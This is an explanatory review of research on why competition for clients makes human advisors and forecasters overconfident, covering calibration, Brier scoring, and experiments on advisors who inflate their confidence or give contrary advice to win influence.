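# How competition pushes advisors and forecasters toward overconfidence

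## What overconfidence is and how competition can produce it

Overconfidence is being more certain of a belief than the evidence supports. Psychologists have mostly studied it as a fault of individual judgment. But people who sell advice, publish forecasts or compete for promotion also have a reason to sound surer than they are, because they need to impress customers and employers. Suppose two financial advisors have read the same reports on a company and are equally well informed about it. One tells a client that the share price has a 70% chance of rising over the next year, and the other says 95%. The client has to choose between them a year before anyone can check. If the client takes certainty as a sign of knowledge, they will hire the second advisor.

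The client's reasoning has some merit, because someone who knew more about the company would have grounds for being surer. But on the day of the sale, the advisor faces no penalty for giving the higher number. Even a year later, the client will learn little from the outcome, because both advisors thought the price would probably rise.

### Three errors under one name

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is believing that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. For example, a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. Researchers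 usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges tend to be too narrow.

Conditions that increase one of these errors can reduce another. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to guess their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own score by an average of 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own score by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Moore and Healy suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others stays closer. Someone who expected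 scores of 5 on a quiz where nearly everyone gets a 1 might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others. She would then overestimate her own score and wrongly believe that she did worse than the others. The theory does not cover overprecision, which appeared on quizzes of every difficulty.

Overprecision is the error that matters most to a client, who needs a judgment about the share and an honest indication of how far to trust it. An advisor's inflated view of his rank among advisors matters less. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, studies overprecision because it bears most directly on the advisor's job of helping someone else reach an accurate answer. A client who hears 95% may invest savings that he would have left in the bank at 70%. Moore and Healy point out that overprecision and overestimation coincide for yes-or-no statements like these, because being too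 sure of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. From here on, "overconfidence" means overprecision.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One bad outcome cannot show that an advisor was overconfident, since events with a true chance of 95% still fail to happen one time in twenty. Testing for overconfidence requires a record of many predictions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), call an advisor calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true at each assigned probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the statements the advisor gave an 80% chance should turn out true. The advisor is overconfident if only 70% of them do, and underconfident if 95% do.

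Suppose four forecasters judge the same 100 statements, of which 70 come true, and each forecaster gives one and the same probability every time.

| Probability stated | Came true | Gap | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 of 100 | 20 points too low | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | none | 0.21 |
| 90% | 70 of 100 | 20 points too high | 0.25 |
| 95% | 70 of 100 | 25 points too high | 0.2725 |

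The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. For the forecaster who always says 90%, each of the 70 true statements adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total and each of the 30 false ones adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the average is (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would get the same score, and the forecaster who always says 95% does worse.

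Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a method, which they credit to Murphy, for splitting the score into three parts. The first reflects how unpredictable the statements are, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second is a penalty for miscalibration, equal to the squared gap, which is 0.04 at 90%. The third, which is subtracted from the other two, is a credit for sorting likely statements from unlikely ones. It is zero in the table because nobody there sorted them. The squared gap is the same whether a forecaster is too timid or too bold, so a poor Brier score alone does not show overconfidence, and one also has to check the direction of the gap.

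A client should want more than calibration. The forecaster who says 70% for each of a hundred statements is perfectly calibrated but not much help. A better-informed forecaster might rate 50 of the statements 95% likely and the other 50 45% likely. If those numbers are right, we should still expect 70 statements to come true, and calibration is still perfect, but the expected Brier score falls to about 0.15. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this concentration of the forecasts sharpness, and hold that forecasters should seek as much of it as calibration allows. Saying 95% is therefore fine when the evidence supports it, and the second advisor's fault is saying it when the evidence supports 70%.

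The score dates from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. (His original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are double those above and run from 0 to 2.) Brier's worry was that forecasters would work out which forecast scored well and issue that one, whatever they thought about the weather. His score removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected penalty is

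p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when r equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 95% adds 0.0625 to the score on average, which is the difference between the second and fourth rows of the table. Brier wrote that a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

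A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

A client choosing between two advisors does not apply a proper scoring rule, or any scoring rule. The fee depends on what the advisor says, and it changes hands before the outcome is in. (Even a proper score loses its hold when only the top scorer wins a prize, because then a forecaster may need an extreme forecast to stand out.)

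### Three routes from competition to overconfidence

Clients hear the confidence an advisor expresses, which may differ from the advisor's private confidence. Van Zant points out that even a record of real conversations between advisors and clients would not show that private confidence, which is one reason to study the question by experiment. Competition could raise only the confidence advisors express, or raise their private confidence too. It could also leave both unchanged and affect only which advisors get heard.

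An advisor who thinks a share price has a 70% chance of rising but says 95% to win the client is practicing strategic inflation. The advisor's private belief has not changed, so the advisor should act on it when misreporting would lose them money. Suppose the advisor is offered a private bet that pays $1 if the price rises and costs $9 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 70% would lose $2 on average and should refuse, while someone who believes it is 95% would gain 50 cents on average.

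A self-deceived advisor takes the bet. The wish to persuade has raised the advisor's own belief, perhaps because people find it easier to be convincing about things they believe. But taking the bet doesn't prove self-deception, since a person who was overprecise all along would take it too. To show that the wish to persuade raised the belief, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to persuade somebody or not, give both groups the same information, and find that the persuaders end up with higher private beliefs.

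Selection can make the forecasts that clients hear more confident even if no advisor changes. Suppose that half of a hundred equally informed advisors always sincerely say 70% and the other half always sincerely say 95%. Their average is 82.5%. If clients give three quarters of their business to the bolder half, the average forecast that a paying client hears is 88.75%. A researcher who followed each advisor would find no change, and would see the shift only by comparing the advisors who won the business with the pool they came from. Promotion inside a firm can work the same way. A survey of successful advisors alone would find plenty of overconfidence but could not show whether success had caused it or resulted from it.

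All three mechanisms can operate at once in the same firm, but they call for different remedies. If advisors are inflating their stated confidence, an employer can learn what they actually believe by paying them privately under a proper scoring rule. An advisor who has deceived himself will respond to the same payment by sincerely reporting a wrong estimate. If the problem is selection, the employer has to change whom it hires and promotes.

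### When inflating pays

A rough condition shows when strategic inflation is worth an advisor's while. Let g be the value of the extra custom that the bolder claim brings in, p the chance that the advisor turns out to be right, d the chance that the client notices an error, and L the loss if the client does, beyond what a more modest forecast would have cost. Inflating pays when

g > (1 − p) × d × L.

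When p = 0.6 and L = 5g, and clients notice a quarter of errors, the expected loss from inflating confidence is 0.4 × 0.25 × 5g = 0.5g. This is less than the gain of g, so the advisor is better off inflating. If clients notice three quarters of errors, the expected loss rises to 1.5g and the advisor is worse off. The gain and the expected loss are equal when clients notice half of errors.

This condition is a simplification, because in practice L probably grows with the boldness of the claim, a bold claim that comes true may bring an extra reward, and many people dislike lying however much they would gain. Still, the condition helps show where the pressure comes from. If a rival picks up every client lost through hedging, g is larger. A forecast that falls due in ten years, or is too vague to be proved wrong, makes d smaller.

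The advisor also has to estimate p, and an overprecise advisor estimates it too high. If the advisor uses 0.8 when the true value is 0.6, and d is 0.75, the expected loss looks like 0.75g when it is really 1.5g, so the advisor will inflate and lose money. Habit could lead to the same mistake. Van Zant argues that advisors may be so used to projecting confidence that they continue even when clients punish it. If so, a rule based on what is profitable would predict their behavior poorly.

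### Overprecision with nobody to impress

Competition does not explain all overprecision, because people are often overprecise even without a client or a rival. In the quiz experiment, Moore and Healy had participants spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores, and paid them for these forecasts by a quadratic scoring rule similar to Brier's. The participants' quiz earnings depended on their rank, but their forecast earnings depended only on accuracy, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Even so, they gave their ranges an average probability of 90.5%, while the ranges contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. That rate rose from 55.1% before participants had seen the quiz to 85.6% just after they had taken it, so better information narrowed the gap but did not close it.

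Older studies found greater overconfidence. In those that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time, although weather forecasters did much better. People's actions also show overconfidence. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, the experimenters penalized misses in one direction more than in the other and measured how far people shifted their estimates toward the safer side. People shifted them less than they should have, given how much they actually knew.

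Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, attributes overprecision, or excessive certainty, to people neglecting the ways they could be wrong, which are often too many to consider. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, say that people are aware that they lack knowledge but do not know how to reflect this in their probabilities. Either explanation could apply to someone who is not competing with anyone.

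Because people are already overprecise without competition, an overconfident advisor is weak evidence on its own that a market has made anyone overconfident. Measuring what competition adds requires a comparison group that faces less competition or none. In *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a companion paper on the same quiz data, Healy and Moore explain that they left competition out as a first step because it might introduce biases of its own. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports one such comparison, in which advisors paired with a single customer were already overconfident and advisors who had to compete for customers were more so.

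## Experiments in which advisors compete to sell their advice

Wake Forest University (2001) announced a series of experiments on how clients choose between bold and cautious advisors. College students read fictional advisors' estimates of the chance that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor. Stone, one of the psychologists who ran the experiments, thought that extreme estimates impress people and also affect how often they believe the advisor has been right.

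Fictional advisors cannot adjust to what clients like, so testing whether advisors do this requires real people as both advisors and clients. Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) reports three such studies. In the first, several advisors compete for clients. In the second, each advisor has one client and no rival. In the third, advisors who differ in quality compete.

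### Selling guesses about people's weight

Moore described an experiment with this design at a psychology conference in San Francisco in May 2009, the year a short version of the paper appeared. New Scientist covered the talk, and the investing blog Crossing Wall Street reprinted the article under the title *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, the guessers bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, a guesser could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had chosen.

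The experimenters had to hide the weights, because guessers who had seen the answer would not need to pay for it. In the first round, the guessers could judge the advisors only by their confidence. In later rounds, they also had some idea of which advisors had been wrong.

The task is artificial, but advisors have information their clients lack, which Van Zant considers typical of real advice. Every photograph also has a correct answer, so the experimenters can compare an advisor's confidence with his accuracy. Van Zant, citing Radzevick and Moore, points out that field data seldom allow that comparison.

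More confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, so buyers were selecting for confidence. The advisors themselves also changed, giving more and more precise answers over the eight rounds.

More precise answers are a problem only if the advisor's knowledge has not improved to match. Suppose the errors in an advisor's best guesses are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 pounds. A range of 25 pounds on either side of the guess will contain the true weight about 79% of the time, but narrowing it to 5 pounds on either side reduces that to about 20%. To get back to 79% with the narrower range, the advisor would have to cut the standard deviation of the errors to 4 pounds.

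*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports that the advisors were overconfident, so getting better at guessing weights with practice could justify at most some of the narrowing in their estimates. The version of the experiment without rivals also counts against practice as the explanation.

### One advisor and one client

An advisor who wants to sell advice might exaggerate even without rivals. Comparing competing advisors with people who guess privately therefore cannot show whether exaggeration comes from competition or from wanting to sell. In their second study, Radzevick and Moore separated the two by giving each client only one advisor. The advisor still had to persuade the client that the advice was worth buying, but did not have to look better than anyone else.

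Advisors in this study were also overconfident, and overconfidence again helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. According to Crossing Wall Street, the steady increase in precision disappeared when guessers only had to decide whether to buy from a single advisor. If practice had caused the increase, it should have appeared with a single advisor too.

Confidence helped advisors sell in both settings but escalated in only one. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a lone advisor offers advice to 100 clients, each of whom buys if the advisor's stated confidence reaches some personal minimum. If those minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, raising stated confidence from 70% to 71% increases sales from 70 clients to 71.

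Now suppose four advisors face the same 100 clients, and every client buys from whoever sounds surest. If all four say 70%, they get 25 clients each. An advisor who goes up to 71% gets all 100, a gain of 75. The rivals then have to match 71%, which returns everyone to 25 clients and gives each the same incentive to go up to 72%. An advisor who dislikes exaggerating and stays at 70% sells nothing, but would have kept 70 clients without rivals.

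Real clients would not respond this mechanically, so a small increase in confidence would gain an advisor fewer than 75 sales. But the model reproduces the pattern in the experiments. A lone advisor has some reason to exaggerate but no reason to keep raising the claim. Competing advisors have to match each other's increases, and once they have all raised their confidence, none of them sells more than before.

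One weakness of this comparison is that it is between two studies, so it depends on their participants and procedures being otherwise alike. Another is that the guesser's options changed along with the number of advisors, since a guesser with one advisor could decline to buy, while a guesser with four was choosing among them. This second difference probably does not explain the result. The risk of losing the sale altogether should make a lone advisor try harder to impress, but the competing advisors were more overconfident.

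Imitation is harder to rule out. Advisors who can see how sure their rivals are may take that certainty as a sign that the photograph is easy to judge, and become surer themselves without any thought of sales. An experimenter could test this by showing lone advisors how confident other advisors had been, while making clear that those advisors were selling to somebody else. If the lone advisors still became more confident, the cause would be the other advisors' example, not competition for clients.

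### Clients avoided advisors who had been wrong

In the later rounds, the guessers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence "more than outweighed" this effect, according to Crossing Wall Street. The article does not give the size of either effect, so it does not show how many errors a confident advisor could make and still sell advice.

Part of the explanation may be that avoiding advisors who have been wrong is a poor way to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a bold advisor and a cautious one have the same knowledge and make the same best guesses, and both are wrong 40% of the time. The bold advisor attracts 20 extra clients per round by sounding surer. Each advisor loses 15 clients in the round after an error, or 6 per round on average, so the bold one is still 20 clients ahead on average. The penalty encourages both advisors to make better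 guesses, but not to be less confident.

To remove the bold advisor's advantage, clients would have to punish confident errors more than tentative ones. In this example, a confident error would have to lose the advisor 50 more clients than a tentative one, because 40% of 50 is 20. If advisors express confidence by giving a narrow range, the bold advisor will also miss more often, so even the same penalty for every miss helps somewhat. Van Zant similarly describes a proper punishment for overconfidence as one that penalizes high confidence only when the judgment turns out to be wrong.

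The guessers also had little evidence about which advisors were good. If one advisor is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent, there is still a 29% chance after seven rounds that the weaker advisor has been right at least as often. A guesser who learned only about the advice he had bought would know even less, because his seven purchases might be spread over four advisors. It may therefore have been reasonable to give the advisors' records little weight, but it was less reasonable to rely on confidence instead, unless confidence was a good guide to accuracy.

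If Stone is right about how people remember confident advisors, the record may be biased as well as short. Clients could remember an advisor who sounds sure as having been right more often than he was, and they would then be lenient toward the advisors who least deserve it.

In a passage that Van Zant quotes, Radzevick and Moore call the damage to clients "largely self-inflicted", since customers reward confidence and do not penalize errors enough. That seems fair to clients as a group but a bit harsh on any individual client, who cannot change what advisors say by refusing to buy from the most confident one, and who may have no better way to choose.

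### When some advisors really are better

If the four advisors are equally good, a client gains nothing by looking for the best one. But real advisors vary, and a client who follows the most confident one may be trying to find the one who knows most. According to Crossing Wall Street, Moore himself said in a 2009 talk that following the most confident person often makes sense because precision and expertise tend to go together. For example, people give narrower ranges when they are familiar with the subject.

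In the third study in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, competition drove overconfidence even when advisors varied in quality. Such variation might have made competition less harmful, because if advisors honestly stated their confidence, clients could use it to tell good advisors from weak ones. But weak advisors could also copy the confidence of good ones.

How much this hurts clients depends on who exaggerates. Suppose two of the four advisors are right 80% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. If all four are honest, clients can buy from the better pair and get correct advice 80% of the time. If all four say 90%, the better advisors overstate their accuracy by 10 points and the weaker ones by 30. A client without a useful record then has to pick at random and gets correct advice 70% of the time.

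Exaggeration does less harm when all advisors exaggerate equally. If each advisor adds 15 points, the better pair say 95% and the weaker pair say 75%, so a client can still tell them apart. A client who knows about the 15 points can subtract them to recover the honest figures. A client who takes the 95% literally will choose the right advisor but may stake too much money on the advice. The harm therefore depends on how much clients discount the advisors' confidence as well as how much the advisors exaggerate. Radzevick and Moore also examined how each side uses and interprets confidence.

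The case in which everyone says 90% resembles the market for "lemons" in George Akerlof's 1970 article, which *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* cites. In markets like the one for used cars, buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars may decide not to sell. Sellers of advice can also claim high quality just by giving a higher number. A good advisor whose honest 80% no longer stands out must either lose business or exaggerate too.

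Researchers disagree about how far confidence indicates knowledge. *Trust is a two way street*, a later paper on what makes advisors persuasive, calls the relation between confidence and accuracy "weak to nonexistent". This contradicts Moore less than it appears to. Moore's example shows that one person may well be surer about familiar subjects than unfamiliar ones. But a client choosing among four strangers on the same subject can rely on confidence only if the surest of them is also the most accurate. That doesn't follow from Moore's example, because people differ in how readily they express certainty.

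According to the New Scientist article, precision does not always indicate expertise. The article gives the example of complex and politicized subjects such as global warming, where scientists who stress uncertainty lose out to activists and lobbyists with a more emphatic message. A weight-guessing experiment cannot test that claim, because people listening to a political argument may also prefer the speaker who agrees with them. When asked what a responsible scientific advisor should do, Moore said he was not sure he had a great answer.

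### Small penalties and quick feedback

An advisor in an eight-round game has little reputation to protect. An error in the first round can reduce sales in at most seven later rounds, and fewer rounds remain as the game goes on. In the last round, an advisor who cares only about sales in the game has nothing to lose by exaggerating. This could lead advisors to express more confidence over time even without competition. Lone advisors did not do so, which suggests that the effect was not enough by itself, though it could have intensified competition in the later rounds. A financial advisor who depends on renewals and referrals for twenty years has much more at stake, and may also face a lawsuit.

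Van Zant raises the related objection that, in Radzevick and Moore's repeated interactions, being exposed as overconfident never hurt advisors more than sounding sure helped them. Advisors who exaggerate under those conditions may have learned what clients reward, or may exaggerate out of habit whatever clients reward. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if overconfidence loses the advisor money. In Van Zant's later experiments it did, and advisors still expressed more overconfidence than people making the same judgments privately.

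The guessers also got faster feedback than clients do in most markets. They could find out within minutes that an advisor had been wrong about a photograph, whereas somebody who buys a ten-year forecast may never check it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), which Moore wrote with Sunita Sah and Robert MacCoun, examined what happens when feedback varies. Confident advisors who proved inaccurate got low credibility ratings. But when feedback was unavailable or costly, people trusted confident advisors again, and they were less likely to check confident advice. The weight-guessing game therefore probably understates the pressure toward overconfidence in markets where feedback is slow, and overstates it where a bad reputation does an advisor serious harm for years.

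Radzevick and Moore's first two studies compare advisors who have rivals with advisors who have none. Van Zant extends this design by comparing advisors who have an audience with people deciding alone, and finds more overconfidence in the advisors. Together, the results suggest that having an audience increases overconfidence and that having rivals increases it further. The two increases should not be added together, because the experiments used different procedures.

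Neither increase by itself shows that advisors are lying. *Trust is a two way street* cites Radzevick and Moore for the claim that advisors strategically inflate their confidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) more cautiously think that overconfident advice at least partly reflects the overprecision advisors share with everybody else, and that some advisors may also exaggerate knowingly because they believe it pays. They cite Radzevick and Moore as part of the published evidence that this belief has some basis.

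The sales results support the claim that exaggerating helps advisors sell their advice, but they cannot show whether the advisors were knowingly exaggerating or had come to believe their own numbers.

Radzevick and Moore have posted their data and materials online, so other researchers can check the analysis or repeat the studies. The most informative repeat would randomly assign advisors in a single experiment to face either no rivals or three. After each sale, researchers would pay the advisors under a proper scoring rule to state privately how likely they thought they were to be right. If competition raised the confidence advisors stated publicly but not their private estimates, they would be exaggerating their confidence to buyers.

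## How advisors respond to a rival and to being ignored

Advisors who competed to sell weight guesses became more confident over the rounds, but that trend combines advisors who were winning clients with advisors who were losing them. The two groups may behave differently, because an advisor with a client can lose that client by being confidently wrong, while an advisor without one has less to lose.

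*Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1989) describes a decision maker who gives each of several experts a weight and revises the weights after seeing what happens. An expert who wants as much weight as possible may not report an honest forecast. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) draws from this work the prediction that advisors should overstate the evidence when the client ignores them and understate it when the client follows them. Social rank theory predicts instead that an ignored advisor should become more cautious, because it holds that people also fear exclusion and that those of low rank behave submissively.

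### Two advisors and one client

Hertz and colleagues tested these predictions with a game in which a client looks for a coin in either a black or a white urn. In each round, the client first chooses which of two advisors to follow. Both advisors then see a grid of 100 black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each advisor names an urn and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Everyone sees both pieces of advice, and the client opens the urn that the chosen advisor named. Because the client chooses before hearing the advice, sounding sure can help an advisor only in later rounds, after the outcome is known.

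Hertz and colleagues ran the game with 58 people online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner. Every participant played an advisor, and a computer played the client and the rival. Only the online group could earn a bonus for being chosen. The researchers compared each confidence rating with the rating the grid justified, which ranged from 1 for an even split to 5 when nearly all the squares were one color.

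The advisors overstated the evidence overall, and did so more when the client was ignoring them. The difference between rounds when they were ignored and rounds when they were chosen was small, with a standardized effect of 0.28, compared with 1.56 for the overall overstatement. The 1.56 depends partly on how the experimenters converted percentages to a five-point scale, since an honest person might rate a 75% chance as a 4 when the experimenters expected a 3. The comparison between ignored and chosen rounds is more reliable because the same people used the same scale in both.

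Advisors exaggerated most when their record was better than their rival's but the client was ignoring them. To compare records, Hertz and colleagues multiplied each advisor's confidence after each round by 1 if the advice was correct and by −1 if it was wrong, then used the difference between the two advisors to update a running comparison. For example, if one advisor was correct with a confidence of 5 and the other was wrong with a confidence of 3, the difference was 8.

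The experimenters sometimes weakened one advisor's evidence to make the client change advisors more often. For example, they showed that advisor a grid with 55 black squares instead of 75. This is a possible flaw in the design, because an advisor with weaker evidence was more likely to lose the client and also had more room on the scale to overstate. But that advisor should usually have had the worse record, and exaggeration was greatest among advisors with the better record, which makes weaker evidence a less likely explanation.

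The same peak appeared in 16 three-person groups in which people played all the roles, although Hertz and colleagues do not report a separate effect of being ignored for these groups. About a third of the participants in the computer-run games instead became more confident when chosen, as social rank theory predicts. People who feared being judged badly were more likely to do this, but the correlation was only 0.25.

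In the scanner, the right temporo-parietal junction, a region associated with working out what other people think, was more active when the client ignored the participant. Activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, rose when the client switched to the participant and fell when the client left.

### Later versions of the game

*Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020) again found higher confidence among ignored advisors in three experiments. *Blend in or stand out* (Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz, 2022) found it in another 65 people, though the effect in any one round was small. Being ignored therefore seems to raise stated confidence fairly reliably, at least in this game and in studies by overlapping research teams. The finding about records is less secure, because in the 2020 experiments advisors'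 confidence did not depend on how well they had performed.

In the first two of these experiments, advisors could give up a little of their fee at the end of each round to raise their chance of being chosen in the next one. Being chosen earned them no money, yet 77 of the 98 participants paid at least once. They were most likely to pay after the client had ignored advice that turned out to be correct. In a control experiment where the payment bought only a better chance of seeing whom the client had chosen, most people never paid. The sums were tiny, but the result suggests that advisors may exaggerate to win a client even when doing so earns them no money.

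Zaatri and colleagues also varied how confident the rival was. Advisors generally matched a rival who was always highly confident. When the rival always gave low confidence ratings, only the more socially anxious advisors lowered theirs to match. If advisors in a real market behave like this, one overconfident advisor could raise the others' confidence much more than one modest advisor could lower it.

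### Why an ignored advisor might contradict the evidence

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, worked out what an advisor should do if being chosen is all that matters. Their client bets on whether black or white will win a lottery, and gives each advisor a weight. After the draw, the client updates the second advisor's weight to

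w₂c₂² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²),

where w₁ and w₂ are the old weights and c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the two advisors gave to the color that won. The client then follows whoever has the higher weight. This rule rewards confident advice that proves correct and penalizes confident advice that proves wrong.

Suppose the favored advisor has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one has 0.2. Both know that white has a 60% chance of winning, and the favored advisor reports this. The table shows the ignored advisor's new weight for each of three possible reports.

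| Ignored advisor's report | If white wins (60%) | If black wins (40%) | Chance of gaining the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% white (honest) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 100% white (overstated) | 0.41 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% black (contradicts the evidence) | 0.01 | 0.56 | 40% |

If the ignored advisor reports honestly, both advisors give the same report and their weights don't change. Overstating the chance of white doesn't help enough, because the favored advisor also gets credit when white wins. But suppose the ignored advisor says 90% black and black wins, when the favored advisor gave black only 40%. The two terms in the formula are then 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for the ignored advisor and 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 for the favored one, so the client switches. The ignored advisor gains from being right when the favored one is not, so if both had said 90% black, the client would have stayed with the favored advisor.

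The contradiction will probably be wrong, and the advisor's weight will then fall from 0.2 to about 0.007. If the client has only one more choice to make, this does the advisor no harm, since the client was already following someone else. It does more harm earlier in the game, because an advisor with a weight of 0.007 could win over the client in the next round only by giving the winning color more than twelve times the probability that the favored advisor gave it. Kurvers and colleagues solved examples from the last two rounds and found the same general pattern in both, but a long career has many more rounds.

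The favored advisor is in the opposite position. If the rival is honest, reporting what the evidence shows is certain to keep the client. Saying 90% white would gain nothing and would lose the client whenever black won, which is 40% of the time. If the rival is gambling, the favored advisor can do well by staying close to 50%, which keeps the client at least three quarters of the time in the last round. When the evidence is strong, though, a forecast that close to 50% is too cautious to be honest.

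An ignored advisor who is only slightly behind does better by exaggerating than by contradicting the rival. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ignored advisor could say 80% white and would have a 60% chance of winning the client, because that would happen whenever white won. Backing black would succeed at most 40% of the time. Kurvers and colleagues analyzed play against an honest rival and found a similar shift, from slight overstatement when the deficit was small to more extreme, contrary advice when it was large.

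### Testing the strategic advisor on clients

Real clients may not update their opinions by this formula, so Kurvers and colleagues tested the strategy in six experiments. The 802 participants played clients and chose between two computer-run advisors over 20 rounds. One advisor always reported the evidence honestly. The other did so when chosen. When it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the less likely color with medium confidence. It did not contradict strong evidence, so it avoided the most obvious mistakes.

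The table gives the results for the weakest evidence, where 15 of the 20 lotteries were really even bets. The trend is the change per round in the log-odds of choosing the strategic advisor. If a typical client starts with a 50% chance of choosing the strategic advisor, a trend of 0.05 raises that chance to about 72% by the last round, and a trend of 0.10 raises it to about 87%.

| Who chose | Sample | Trend (95% interval) |
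|---|---|---|
| Individuals online, paid for correct bets | 40 | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) |
| Individuals online, flat fee | 35 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Individuals online, repeat of the first test | 45 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| Individuals in a laboratory | 60 | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.11) |
| Majority votes in a laboratory | 30 groups | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Individuals online, control for group votes | 50 | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) |
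| Majority votes online | 25 groups | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) |
| Pairs who discussed each choice | 50 pairs | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |

The strategic advisor gained an advantage in every setting, but the advantage was almost zero in the third test, which used the same setup as the first. Its size is therefore uncertain. Neither voting nor discussion removed it. Kurvers and colleagues had thought that pairs might recognize the tactic through discussion, but the pairs also came to prefer the strategic advisor.

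Clients were generally most likely to switch advisors when they had just lost a bet and the advisor they ignored had recommended the other color. Switching is understandable, and it is reasonable if the outcome shows which advisor knows more, but the outcome shows very little about that when the lottery is close to a coin toss.

The clients lost no money by switching, because the strategic advisor gave false advice only when ignored and became honest once chosen. The experiments therefore show that false advice can win clients, but not how much following it would hurt them. A human advisor who won a client this way might not become honest so quickly.

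### Exaggeration, false advice and agreement

Hertz and colleagues measured how much human advisors inflated their confidence, while Kurvers and colleagues measured how well false advice worked when a computer gave it. Kurvers and colleagues did not test whether an advisor who only exaggerated, while still recommending the likelier color, would have attracted as many clients.

Human advisors seem to prefer exaggerating the evidence to contradicting it. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that ignored advisors in the earlier games showed this pattern, perhaps because they cared about their self-image or their reputation outside the game. They also write that advisors stopped exaggerating once the client chose them, but the 2017 estimates imply that these advisors only exaggerated a little less. Those advisors never reported their beliefs privately, so some may have been sincere.

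Still, the findings suggest that advisors have the most reason to exaggerate when they are being ignored. A client who asks an ignored advisor for a second opinion is therefore asking someone with more reason to exaggerate than their current advisor. This pressure may also help explain why competition raises confidence. If two equally popular advisors share one client, each is ignored half the time, but with ten advisors each is ignored 90% of the time. Kurvers and colleagues suspect that more rivals would push the best strategy further from the truth, as happens in large forecasting contests, but they studied only two advisors.

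Rejection can also make advisors more agreeable. Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, asked people to advise a supposed partner on property prices. In one study, 111 advisors saw the partner's opinion and then learned whether the partner had accepted their advice. Some partners preferred advice that agreed with them and others preferred advice that did not, and the advisors adapted to whichever they faced. A further study with 100 people found that advisors adapted even when the partner rarely accepted anything. These advisors had no rival to stand out from, and they could see what the partner already thought. In the urn game, the client had no opinion about the coin, so an ignored advisor could not win the client back by agreeing.

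## Whether clients punish overconfidence and whether advisors then hold back

The advisors in Luo, Zhang and Pan's studies learned what kind of advice their partner preferred and gave more of it. If advisors also exaggerate their confidence because clients reward it, they should stop once clients punish it. Researchers have tested both parts of this explanation by studying whether clients want certainty and whether advisors become more modest when expressing certainty loses them clients.

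### Clients accept uncertain advice but not hesitant advisors

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that separated an advisor's confidence from the certainty of the advice. For example, an advisor can state firmly that a team has a 57% chance of winning, or say hesitantly that it will win. People preferred confident advisors to advisors who were "not sure", but they did not dislike advice that was itself uncertain.

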